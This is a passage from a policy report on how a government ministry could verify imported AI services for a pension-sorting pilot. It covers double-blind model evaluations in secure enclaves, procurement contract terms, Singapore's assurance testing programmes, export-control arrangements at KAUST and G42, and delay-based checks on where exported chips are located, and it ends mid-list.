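Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so about 96% of the time went to steps carried out by people.

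However, OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not achieve its central aim of protecting two organisations' real secrets at once. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. The organisations intended to measure how long each took to collect its internal approvals, which would have been more useful to a ministry than the 28 minutes, but the published account doesn't include that figure.

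In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a follow-up that used real secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with safety questions that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with private questions about harmful content in a local context.

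*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways in which the evaluators still had to trust Google. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting all of it. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. An enclave normally protects a customer as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. Here the cloud company also owned the model, so the evaluators relied partly on Google for proof that Google couldn't read their questions. This is still better than sending the questions through an ordinary customer account, where the company receives them as plain text.

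According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck, and the enclave itself adds less than 5% to the computing. They report no attempt to break the protection, so the trial is weak evidence that the enclave would withstand an attack, though it is good evidence that wary organisations will agree to such a test.

The ministry could use an enclave if its supplier won't let the laboratory keep a copy of the model. The supplier's lawyers and engineers would then need the draft agreement and the code in December, because neither has to wait for the hardware.

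### A way to buy the trial

The pension pilot involves three purchases. The engineering costs £70,000 and only the supplier that runs the service can do it, so the ministry has to amend its existing contract with that supplier. It can buy the laboratory's work and the independent tester's work separately.

Procurement staff often hear about a trial only after the project team has chosen a tool and more or less promised its maker the work. They may then have to start again. The law limits how far a public body can change a contract without opening it to competition, and competitors may challenge a free trial that turns into a large order. The team should therefore ask for a route before it names a supplier. The best route depends on what the buyer needs:

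- **A check on a service the body already buys.** An amendment to the contract is usually quickest, provided that the change is small.
- **A new service with the check built in.** Britain's Procurement Act 2023 lets public bodies design a competition in stages, and a paid trial can be one of them.
- **A tool that nobody sells yet.** A research and development competition, like those in Britain's £100 million scheme, can pay for a prototype.
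- **Work that only one organisation can do.** A direct award avoids the competition, as with the contract for Britain's measurement centre, but the buyer has to be able to justify it.

For the first two routes, the buyer should publish the price and conditions of any extension at the start. Losing bidders then can't complain that they didn't know about the possible extension or its terms.

Korea is trying to adapt its checks on AI to how agencies buy it. According to the OECD's *AI-Specific Evaluation Framework for Public Procurement in Korea*, the country's Public Procurement Service found that criteria written for ordinary goods didn't adequately cover a model's performance, data dependencies and risks. The new framework has separate approaches for innovation procurement, products the state designates as "excellent", and framework contracts with several suppliers. The added criteria include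 whether the model suits the task, how robust and transparent it is, and how the supplier will manage risks over the system's life.

This makes sense because a new prototype can't have a long operating record, but a product that hundreds of agencies can order from a list should. A future version could require checkable evidence of the model's identity in framework contracts, since each contract would cover many buyers.

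But the framework is non-binding and still under development. It has influenced the design of evaluation tracks in two of the purchasing programmes, but its other benefits, such as keeping out ordinary software sold as AI, are still only expected. The Procurement Service found the work harder than it had expected because the technology kept changing, buyers had little capacity to evaluate it, and nobody had a clear test for what counts as an AI product. A ministry can use the criteria now, but it will need experts to apply them.

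### The CETaS system card and contract terms

Powell and Oswald offer a more detailed method for the supplier's side of the work. At its centre is a system card, a document that the supplier and the government customer fill in together. One part summarises the system, and the others cover:

- its purpose and legal basis, including any option that doesn't use an algorithm;
- the supply chain, with the source of the data, hardware and models, and a named contact at each company involved;
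- performance and security;
- ethical questions such as fairness and privacy;
- plans for monitoring, updates and review.

Many AI companies already publish similar cards, but Powell and Oswald found that these often mix claims with evidence. Suppliers tend to advertise their product's strengths, and non-experts find it hard to spot what is missing. On the CETaS card, suppliers are therefore asked for evidence behind each claim. Approved guidance would set out what is good enough and offer a choice of methods to suit each use. People who did not fill in the card should assess it, and they should decide in advance which answers would rule a system out, such as a refusal to disclose where the training data came from.

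The card works only if the supplier cooperates, so Powell and Oswald want the contract to require it. One interviewee said, "Contract is king". The ministry could adapt their list for the pension pilot as shown below. The time limits, the notice of model changes and the option to extend are additions for this example.

| Subject | Term for the pension pilot |
|---|---|
| Inspection | The ministry, or an independent inspector it chooses, may inspect filters and routing rules once a month and make two unannounced checks |
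| Evidence | The supplier provides seeds and settings within two working days of a request and keeps them for a year |
| Trade secrets | The laboratory uses the reference model only in a place that both sides have approved |
| Model changes | The supplier gives ten working days' notice and keeps the old version in service until the laboratory has evaluated the new one; it may install urgent security fixes at once if it tells the ministry the same day |
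| Faults | The supplier reports and repairs faults, and saves a time-stamped copy of the system whenever a check fails |
| The ministry's data | The supplier may not use applications to improve its products without written permission |
| Extension | The ministry may extend the check at a fixed price if the pilot meets its exit criteria |

The term on model changes needs the most thought. The claim concerns the files that the laboratory evaluated in January, so an upgrade in May would make it false even if the new model were better. The ministry could ban upgrades for three months, but the supplier may charge for keeping an old version running. If the ministry allows upgrades, it needs money to evaluate the new model. The £30,000 reserve might cover one such evaluation, but probably not two.

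Contract terms take longest to agree when the ministry asks for them after signing, because the supplier then has little reason to accept them. The ministry should attach its draft terms to the first letter it sends. It can draw on existing clauses, though British lawyers would have to adapt them. Powell and Oswald point to standard clauses from the City of Amsterdam, which require suppliers to disclose technical details and explain individual decisions, and to European Union clauses for both high-risk and other AI.

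A supplier may offer a warranty instead of evidence, promising compensation if it switches models. Powell and Oswald think warranties might sometimes make up for what a supplier won't disclose, though perhaps not in national security. A warranty would add little in the ministry's case, since the ministry would still have to prove that the supplier had switched models.

The CETaS method is still a proposal. Powell and Oswald illustrate it with hypothetical cases, and their main recommendation is to try it on real ones. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, a summary on the British government's website, lists two limitations: the method needs considerable staff and a range of expertise, and suppliers may not want to share all the information it requires. A completed card also can't prove which model is running today, but it is a good place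 to record the results of a check that can prove this.

### Staff who can read the results

Several of Powell and Oswald's interviewees thought that government buyers lacked the skills to judge AI systems, and one called ignorance the biggest limit on buying effective ones. Hiring a specialist could take longer than the whole pension pilot. The ministry can borrow one from another part of government, as Powell and Oswald suggest, and have the specialist and the contract manager practise responding to invented results. They need to agree, for example, on what to do if the laboratory finds one mismatch in 600 applications and the supplier blames a faulty server.

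The ministry also needs people who remember how the system was developed, as *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, designed a way for outsiders to review an AI system from the first idea to its daily use. The reviewer interviews everyone from senior managers to the people the system affects, and collects the data, code and documents. The reviewer then gives each stage two marks, one for how people did the work and one for the results, on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The system as a whole gets one of four grades, the lowest of which means the reviewer had too little access to judge.

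The researchers tried this on two real systems. The first was a large private firm's tool for labelling business documents, which the firm had already abandoned. The researchers interviewed four of the people who had worked on it. Managers had wanted to show that the firm was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the idea would work. The intended users had not asked for the tool, disliked it in testing and never got a working version.

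The second was a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing. The researchers interviewed seven people there. Three successive teams had developed the tool, and one user found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. The same user wanted to know how the tool affected people applying for help but had no way to find out. This user also struggled with some of the researchers' questions and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all.

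These findings are useful, and a reviewer needed only an hour or two with each person to get them. They don't show that the method works better than an ordinary review. The researchers tested their own method, had no comparison group, and used the first system to help design the marking scheme, so only the trial on the housing tool came close to being independent. They also collected no data on how well either system performed, so half of the scheme is untested. Kim and colleagues describe the evidence as exploratory. Six outside experts mostly liked the method after a ten-minute presentation, but one couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for it.

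The ministry can already use the part that takes little work. Before April, somebody should write down who chose the model, what the laboratory examined and why the pass marks were set where they are. They should also ask a few clerks, in plain language, what usually goes wrong with pension applications, because the clerks may know about errors that the laboratory's staff would never think of.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

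A public body without its own testers can hire outside ones, but it needs to know which firms are suitable. In February 2025 Singapore began a programme that introduced organisations using generative AI to firms that test it. The AI Verify Foundation ran the programme with its parent, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The programme's aims included shaping future standards and expanding the market for outside assurance, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*.

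Organisations volunteered in February, and the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA paired 17 of them with 16 testing firms. The tests took place in March and April, and the results came out on 29 May. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and their applications covered ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. Twelve of the 17 applications were for internal use and five were for outside users. A person stayed involved in the work of 12 of the 17.

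The rules kept the exercise close to real use. Every application had to be live or about to go live, and proofs of concept were not eligible. The tester had to be independent of the organisations that built or used the application, and had to test the whole application, including its links to databases and other software, because a sound model can still fail if it uses the wrong records. Most applications used a language model in several ways. Fifteen summarised text, 13 looked up documents before answering, 12 extracted data, ten held conversations and eight classified things or made recommendations.

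The organisations chose what to test, and most were interested in accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules specific to their use, and harmful content. They found it hard to decide what to test and to find test data. Ready-made benchmarks were rarely useful except for checking harmful content in applications open to the public. Most teams wrote their own test cases, and many added deliberate attacks or simulations of unusual situations.

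Judging the answers was also difficult. People could not read enough of them, so many teams used another language model to mark them. Participants warned that these models make mistakes and that their marks need checking against those of human markers. The foundation recommends looking at the steps inside an application as well as its final answer, particularly when an AI agent works in several stages.

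The measured results are all counts of how many took part, what the applications did and which methods the testers used. The rest is participants' opinion, including the advice on test data, the warnings about AI judges and the view that human experts are essential at every stage. These opinions deserve some weight because they come from people who had just done the work. But a buyer can't tell how much an outside test adds, because the report's summary omits how many faults the testers found, how many of those the organisations' own tests had missed, and whether anyone delayed a launch as a result.

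Participants also asked for more training, common standards, accreditation for testers and cheaper automated tools. Some of them had a commercial interest in these measures. Resaro, a testing firm, argued that accreditation would make results more consistent, and a year later it was among the firms interested in becoming accredited. Resaro may be right, but the buyers' views would be better evidence of demand.

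### The sandbox and accreditation

The AI Verify Foundation turned the pilot into a permanent scheme in July 2025. Its *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) explains that the foundation tries to match each applicant with a tester, and that the tests run on the applicant's or the tester's own systems. Regulators may observe if the applicant agrees, but they don't certify the application. Participants publish their methods, difficulties and effort, but the results stay private unless they choose to share them.

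Keeping results private probably persuades more organisations to join, but it means that other buyers can learn only how to run a test, not whether it was worthwhile. A public body that joins such a scheme should ask permission to publish at least the number of serious faults found and what it did about them.

By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest group of 13 included a chatbot that answers questions about diagnosis, treatment and doses from junior doctors at Changi General Hospital, a public hospital. The number of wrong answers it gives matters a great deal to people outside the organisation.

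The same month, Singapore announced a programme to accredit testing firms, which it planned to open in the third quarter of 2026. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors will check a firm's technical skills, finances, capacity and record. Applying is free and accreditation lasts 12 months. Britain intends to start by certifying individual professionals instead. Accrediting firms seems more useful to a ministry that needs a whole team, although a firm may lose its best tester soon after it is accredited.

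Accrediting a testing firm doesn't guarantee that the systems it tests are safe, and a test doesn't cover later changes to the system. Singapore also expects accredited firms to commit to doing business there, so a foreign ministry may find that few of its local testers are accredited.

Singapore is also working on a common testing method. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes its proposal for an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI with benchmarks and deliberate attacks. A common method should make it easier to compare two firms' results, which accreditation alone can't do.

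If ready-made test data is rarely suitable, the ministry should start writing the pension pilot's 600 invented applications in December. At 20 minutes each, they will take 200 hours, or more than five weeks of one person's time.

### Money for August

Singapore's foundation introduces organisations to testers for free, but the testers may charge for their work. Some tested for free the first time, and the foundation warns that they may want a commercial return next time. It is working on grants to cover part of the fee. A free first test helps an organisation get started, but the organisation may have no budget to repeat the test, even if it was useful.

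The ministry could have the same trouble in August 2027. The head of pension operations makes the decision on 30 July, four months into the financial year, when the ministry will already have committed most of the money to other projects. The check costs £60,000 a year, so the ministry needs £40,000 to run it from August to March. Without that money, the model might start sorting a tenth of applications just as the check stops.

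Finance staff usually resist paying for something that may not work. The project team can reduce this resistance by asking in December for a conditional £40,000. The ministry would release the money only if the pilot met its criteria for expansion, and would otherwise return it to the general budget on 1 August. If that is too much, the team should ask for £15,000, which would keep the check running for three months while the ministry finds the rest. The supplier and laboratory would then not have to move their staff to other work.

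## Running a pilot on imported AI services and data centres

The ministry could lose its pension service overnight, even with an owner, a contract and money for August, because the supplier is foreign and has to obey its own government. Many importers face this risk with the United States, whose companies supply most advanced AI chips and many of the leading models.

The exporting country wants proof that people it has barred do not have access to its chips and models, and that nobody uses them for banned work such as designing weapons. The importer wants to know that its data stays private, that the model is the one it agreed to, and that the service will keep running.

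### What technology can prove to each side

| Who asks | Claim | What technology can contribute | What it leaves to people and contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter | The chips are where the licence requires | Location checks, attestation | Inspections, penalties for resale |
| Exporter | Only approved people use them | Secure logins, usage logs | Checking identities before opening accounts |
| Exporter | Nobody does banned work | Records of how large each job was and how long it ran | Reviewing projects, judging their purpose |
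| Importer | The supplier cannot read the data | Confidential computing, with keys the importer controls | Trust in the chip maker; rules for data that leaves the protected area |
| Importer | The model is the agreed one | Recomputation, or attestation tied to the model's hash | Notice of changes, evaluation of new versions |
| Importer | The service will continue | Very little | Backup suppliers, rights to run a local copy, trained staff |

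Signed measurements can show which model answered a request, but they cannot verify that service will continue, because a foreign government could later order the provider to stop. The importer can only limit the harm from an interruption, through contract terms and an alternative it has already tested.

The exporter's and importer's aims can also conflict. To find out whether a job is permitted, the exporter's checker could read the job's inputs and outputs, which the importer wants to prevent. Or it could collect only telemetry, such as how many chips a job used and for how long. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper from Alvarez & Marsal, a consulting firm that sells this kind of checking, treats the problem as only partly solved. Telemetry might reveal that somebody is training a large model after declaring a small simulation, but it could hardly distinguish an airflow simulation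 for a wind turbine from one for a missile.

Confidential computing worsens the conflict, since a cloud company that can't read its customers' data can't see what they are doing with it. Alvarez & Marsal responds that the company still decides who gets access and remains responsible for that decision. In practice, the exporter has to rely heavily on vetting people and projects beforehand, but an approved customer may be running a service for people nobody has vetted.

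### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US order to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fortune (2026) reports that officials feared people could get round the models' safeguards.

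The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what changes, if any, had satisfied the department's concerns about access by foreigners. The episode therefore doesn't show that a nationality check, or any other tool, ended the suspension.

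Suppose the ministry had been using Fable 5 to sort 400 pension applications a day, each of which would otherwise take a clerk 20 minutes. The outage covered 12 full working days, so clerks would have had 4,800 extra applications to read, or 1,600 hours of work. The order arrived at 10:21 on Friday night, London time, and the ministry would have needed about 18 full-time clerks from Monday morning.

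The restriction applied only to foreigners, but everybody lost the service because there was no working nationality check. With one, American customers could have kept using it. An importer such as the ministry would still have lost access, because the US government considers nearly all of the ministry's clerks foreign nationals.

A check might help an importer regain access later in such an episode, since approved organisations got Mythos 5 back first. A ministry that can say exactly who uses the model is better placed to ask for approval than one whose clerks share logins. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. The ministry should take legal advice before it compiles a list of users' nationalities,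 because discrimination law limits what an employer can do with one.

A tested fallback is more useful. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a customer that had already evaluated an older one could have switched that evening. The ministry's draft contract requires the supplier to keep the old version running until the laboratory has evaluated the new one. Extending that period by six months would provide a fallback fairly cheaply. It wouldn't help if an order covered all of a supplier's models. The ministry would then need a supplier in another country or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run.

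The better reason to spend money on this is that some of those 4,800 people would have waited weeks longer for their pensions. Staff costs alone don't justify spending much. At £25 an hour, 1,600 hours cost £40,000, so if the chance of such an outage is one in ten in a given year, the expected cost is £4,000 a year.

Alvarez & Marsal conclude more broadly that computing power inside an institution's own verified data centre is not exposed to this kind of interruption. They are partly right, because a letter to an American company can't shut down an open-weight model that runs on chips the ministry owns. But the ministry would depend on permission to import the chips, and that permission can expire, as a company in Abu Dhabi has found.

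### KAUST's Shaheen III GPU partition

Alvarez & Marsal's white paper presents two deployments as models for others, one at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia and one at the Abu Dhabi company G42. The firm discloses that it is the US-approved security consultant for the KAUST system. Its team helped design the G42 deployment while working for a different firm. The white paper proposes making outside consultants a regular part of large AI exports, so its claims need checking against other sources where possible.

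The GPU partition is the newer part of the Shaheen III supercomputer and contains 2,800 NVIDIA GH200 chips. KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025) records that the university took ownership of the chips from the manufacturer, HPE, in October 2025. It did so under licence conditions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that controls such exports. The licence does not appear to be public, so outsiders have to work out its terms from the rules KAUST gives its users.

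The fullest rules are in KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024). They cover the part of Shaheen III that uses ordinary processors, and a smaller cluster called Ibex. The GPU conditions may well be stricter. To use the ordinary processors, an outside researcher goes through these steps:

1. The researcher's organisation submits an application signed by someone with authority to bind it.
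2. The researcher submits a personal application and a project proposal. KAUST (2025) asks applicants, among other things, whether they have research agreements that restrict publication or the nationality of participants.
3. KAUST checks the organisation and the researcher against the US government's list of restricted parties.
4. A university committee assesses the project, which has to fall within approved fields such as desalination, climate, health or materials science.
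5. The project's leader reports at least every three months on everything the project has done on the machine.

The rules ban military and intelligence work, weapons, missiles and certain nuclear activities. Organisations and nationals from China and Russia can still apply, subject to screening and the licence conditions, but Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria are not on the list of eligible countries. KAUST can take weeks to establish who someone is before it opens an account, whereas Anthropic had to establish this immediately for customers who already had access.

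KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU* describes further controls on access to the GPU partition. Off-campus users must join the university's private network, then log in to a virtual desktop, which runs on KAUST's own machines and sends only the picture to the user's screen. Logging in requires a password and a second check through an app called Duo. KAUST restricts users' access while they are travelling in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The system's working storage is encrypted, according to KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU Partition* (2026).

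Each user can have up to 64 GPUs and must justify any request for more. KAUST may have set this limit to share the machine fairly, but it also restricts what anyone can produce in secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model. That would take about five years on 64 comparable chips, or about six weeks on all 2,800 of the machine's chips. Anyone who wanted to train a model of that size would have to ask for more chips, and somebody could refuse the request.

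Alvarez & Marsal add that KAUST has had a committee for reviewing computing projects since 2009 and extended its work to cover AI models, end uses and data. They give few details of the controls on trained models, which matter a great deal because a model's weights are much easier to smuggle out than a cabinet of chips. The firm planned to publish a technical annex on protecting weights in autumn 2026.

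The committee checks projects, Alvarez & Marsal checks the university, and BIS sets the conditions. This is better than leaving everything to the operator. However, the researchers write the three-monthly reports themselves, and a researcher doing banned work is unlikely to mention it. KAUST could compare each report with the records of its job scheduler, the software that assigns work to the chips. If a project reported 20,000 GPU-hours and the scheduler recorded 60,000, someone should investigate the difference.

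The published results are mostly about speed and research. The partition ranked 18th among the world's supercomputers in November 2025 and 22nd the following June. Alvarez & Marsal report that the project met the timetables of the manufacturer, BIS and the university, and that researchers have used it for climate modelling, genomics and Arabic-language AI. This is decent evidence that scientists can do useful work under the controls, but it doesn't show whether the controls catch misuse. KAUST doesn't appear to have published how many applications it refused, how many jobs it stopped, or whether anyone has tested the process with an invented applicant from a barred organisation.

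### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

In November 2025 the United States approved the export of up to 70,000 advanced chips to G42 and to HUMAIN, a Saudi company. Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* reports that both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that the US Bureau of Industry and Security would deal with them directly on monitoring. Because the requirements are unpublished, other importers can't copy them. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, calls them a "vague mandate" and wants the government to publish them.

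G42 runs regulated chips inside its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), which it says it developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. G42 lists the controls as physical and digital access restrictions, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and the separation of regulated work from everything else. They follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. A company press release, carried by AAP as *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, says the RTE was approved under Commerce Department guidelines. These controls are sensible, but G42 lists only categories, and a bank could probably give a similar list. A buyer would also want to know details such as how often G42 reviews its logs and what happens when a check fails.

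The strongest outside confirmation comes from the US State Department. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes a department statement that calls the RTE "already operational" and links the UAE's access to chips with "demonstrable security compliance". This establishes that the RTE exists and that American officials take it seriously, but it does not show how well the controls work.

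In an undated announcement, G42 said it intends to develop an "Assurance Compute Framework", although Alvarez & Marsal describe the company as already operating under it. G42 plans to keep a continuous record of where its chips are and who controls them, and to use cryptography to track their use down to individual tokens. In the spring, according to the State Department, G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the shared record. G42 may have made progress since then, but an importer shouldn't treat the tracking as proven.

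The achievements that Alvarez & Marsal cite are also weak evidence for the controls. Med42, a medical model, dates from October 2023, two years before the chip approval. Jais 2, an Arabic model, came out only weeks after the approval, probably too soon for the new chips to have contributed much. The supercomputer whose world ranking they mention is in Buffalo, New York, so it is not an example of controlling exported chips.

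*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a US rule in force since 10 July, now allows G42 and its cloud company, Core42, to receive advanced chips without a licence. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies by then or BIS approves them again. The rule does not mention the RTE, so it is unclear whether the conditions from November 2025 apply to these chips. The expiry date may serve a similar purpose to those conditions, since it gives G42 a good reason to keep BIS satisfied.

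Other companies in the UAE can apply for the same treatment. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, and BIS considers the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". Good evidence from a pilot might therefore help an applicant, though the rule does not specify what evidence would be enough.

### Why other importers may not be able to repeat this

Alvarez & Marsal call KAUST and G42 "flagship proofs, not yet a population". Both had head-of-state backing, several years to design their systems, individually negotiated licence conditions and long-term help from advisers. The next projects are unlikely to have all of these. Two successes also can't show how often such projects fail, especially when they were chosen by the people describing them.

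The admission is fairly credible because it weakens the firm's claim that its approach already works. But it also supports the firm's case for a standard route that would regularly involve outside consultants.

Alvarez & Marsal estimate that a typical large AI programme starting from nothing would take 12 to 36 months to be running at scale with its checks in place. They estimate that the checks would cost a single-digit percentage of the programme's total, or between £500,000 and £4.5 million for a £50 million programme. The main shortage is of people who understand export law, AI security and cloud computing and can also deal with regulators. G42's current approval lasts about nine months, which is less than the 12-month minimum in the estimate, so an importer on similar terms might finish its controls after its permission had expired.

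A smaller importer can still adopt many of KAUST's measures. An existing research or procurement committee can review projects, and application forms, a second login check and a limit on chips per user cost little. The ministry needs even fewer controls because it is importing a service and has no chips to guard. Its pilot should focus on privacy, the model's identity and what happens if the service stops.

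### Who should pay for confidential computing

Existing products address importers' privacy concerns better than their other concerns, but the protection costs extra. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States should pay part of that extra cost. The money would come through the American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of US companies selling complete AI systems abroad.

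Foreign governments worry that American authorities could obtain their data, or that American companies could switch off their systems. CNAS argues that verbal assurances won't settle these fears, but that confidential computing can at least protect the data. By April 2026 at least two US providers offered it in data centres in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa. Some buyers can't afford it, so CNAS proposes subsidising it for sensitive work in areas such as health, finance and defence, and favouring bids that specify which work needs it.

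Restricting the subsidy in this way greatly reduces the cost. Suppose a ministry spends £1 million a year on cloud AI and confidential computing adds 25%. Protecting everything would cost an extra £250,000 a year. If only a fifth of the work is sensitive, the extra cost falls to £50,000, and a subsidy covering half of that would leave the ministry paying £25,000. These figures are invented, because CNAS does not estimate how much confidential computing adds to the price or what the scheme would cost.

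The proposal is reasonable, and the exporter also benefits if it wins a sale that would otherwise have gone to a competitor. But the importer should find out who verifies the attestation. In Google DeepMind's trial with outside evaluators, Google's own services verified it, and a foreign government may not accept that arrangement for its pension records. The importer should also budget for the full price in case the subsidy ends.

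Confidential computing doesn't keep a service running, because a supplier can switch off a system even if it can't read the data. CNAS treats continuity as a separate problem and warns that keeping all data in one country can make disruptions worse. Iranian strikes on the UAE knocked out two of Amazon's three data centres there and disrupted banking and payments, and the country's data residency rules limited the use of backups abroad. A ministry might store encrypted backups abroad and keep the keys at home. CNAS also recommends offering open-weight models to countries that want more control, and involving local firms, as the American company MeetKai did in Honduras by working through the state telecoms company.

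### Tests that fit the importing country

A model may be exactly the one an importer agreed to and still work badly for the importer's own people. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief by Dias for Partnership on AI, examines this problem in developing countries, drawing on interviews with 20 assurance practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. Most assurance methods come from rich countries and use English, which fewer than one person in five worldwide can speak. These methods can easily miss a fault that appears only in another language.

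Translating a test is often not enough to adapt it for another country. A widely used test of bias, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), covers age, disability, race, religion and several other characteristics, but not caste, so a model could pass it and still treat Indian applicants unfairly. To adapt the test for India, researchers first went through its question templates by hand, removing some and adding others, and annotators checked that the new set made sense locally. The researchers then machine-translated it into seven Indian languages and had people check the translations. They also needed new measures of bias before they could run the first experiment.

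This takes months, and the resources are often missing. Access to a closed model for testing can cost thousands of dollars. Dias cites a study that found 75% of the world's GPU clusters are in the United States and only 33 countries host data centres able to train or run AI. Many of the practitioners named the lack of computing power as a major obstacle.

In a rich country, too, a test can miss faults that affect only some groups. Suppose 80% of a ministry's applicants write in the main language, and the model makes mistakes on 2% of their applications and 12% of the rest. The overall error rate would be 4%, which is within a 5% limit but hides a serious problem for a fifth of applicants. The pilot therefore needs a pass mark for each language. Translating the ministry's 600 invented applications into two more languages would add 300 hours of work, at 15 minutes to translate and check each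 one.

Dias also recommends that developing countries pool resources and work together. Neighbouring countries with a common language could start by sharing test questions, which are easy to copy, but they should keep some questions private so that suppliers can't train models on them.

### Terms to settle before the pilot

An importer should get these points in writing before any equipment or data moves. The periods are suggestions.

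1. The supplier lists every export licence or approval that the service depends on, with expiry dates, and reports any change within one working day.
2. If a government orders the supplier to stop, the supplier tells a named official the same day, returns the importer's data if the law allows, and refunds payments for the missing service. No contract can oblige a company to disobey its own government.
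3. The importer names a fallback that it has already evaluated, and staff practise switching to it within two working days. For essential services, at least one fallback should not depend on the same foreign government.
4. The two sides agree what the supplier may record about users, including nationality, and who may see it.
5. The exporter's checkers may see agreed facts, such as the number of chips and hours used, but not letters, prompts or replies. If they need to see more, a named official on each side has to agree.
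6. The importer decides which work needs confidential computing, who holds the keys and who verifies the attestation.
7. The contract identifies the model by the hash of its files, its numerical precision and its standing instructions, and sets a notice period for changes.
8. Both sides accept the verifier, which must not have designed or sold the system it checks. They also agree who pays it.
9. Local experts write or adapt the tests, with a separate pass mark for each main language or group.
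10. The importer decides which encrypted backups may leave the country, and where they may go.
11. After a failed check, the operator has five working days to explain before the importer withholds payment or the exporter holds back further chips, except in an emergency that the contract defines.
12. If the importer is buying chips, the supplier states in writing whether it could still repair and update them after an export approval lapsed.

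## Checking where exported AI chips are, as a worked case

An exporter has to vet people to learn much of what it wants to know about its chips, such as who uses them and why. A chip's location is easier to check by machine, because the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return limits how far away it can be. The US Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check, but there is little public evidence of how well signal timing works at customers' sites.

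On 3 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing NVIDIA chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

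Nobody knows how many exported AI chips have gone missing. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written to defend the bill of that name, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each, were smuggled to China in 2024. A Financial Times investigation that Transformer cites found that $1 billion of NVIDIA chips reached China in three months. At that rate and the same prices, 80,000 to 110,000 chips would reach China a year, which is the same order of magnitude as the first estimate.

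Court cases and trade records cover less but are easier to check. American prosecutors have accused people linked to the server maker Super Micro of scheming to send about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. C4ADS, a non-profit that studied transactions from 2022 to 2025, could identify only $13.4 million of restricted chips moving through regional trade routes, according to *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* in Tom's Hardware. The larger totals therefore depend heavily on inference.

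A supplier's own count may not be enough to show where its chips are either. In November, Huang said that NVIDIA had counted every GPU deployed by Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation. At the hearing, he said that some attempts to inspect Megaspeed's shipments were refused, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He added that NVIDIA had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

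### From a delay to a distance

Suppose a licence allows a company to run a chip in Kuala Lumpur. Delay-based location verification would check this as follows:

1. The company enters the chip's identity and declared site in a register.
2. A landmark, a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip a challenge and starts a clock. The challenge is a random number that the server has never used before, so nobody can prepare a reply in advance.
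3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate.
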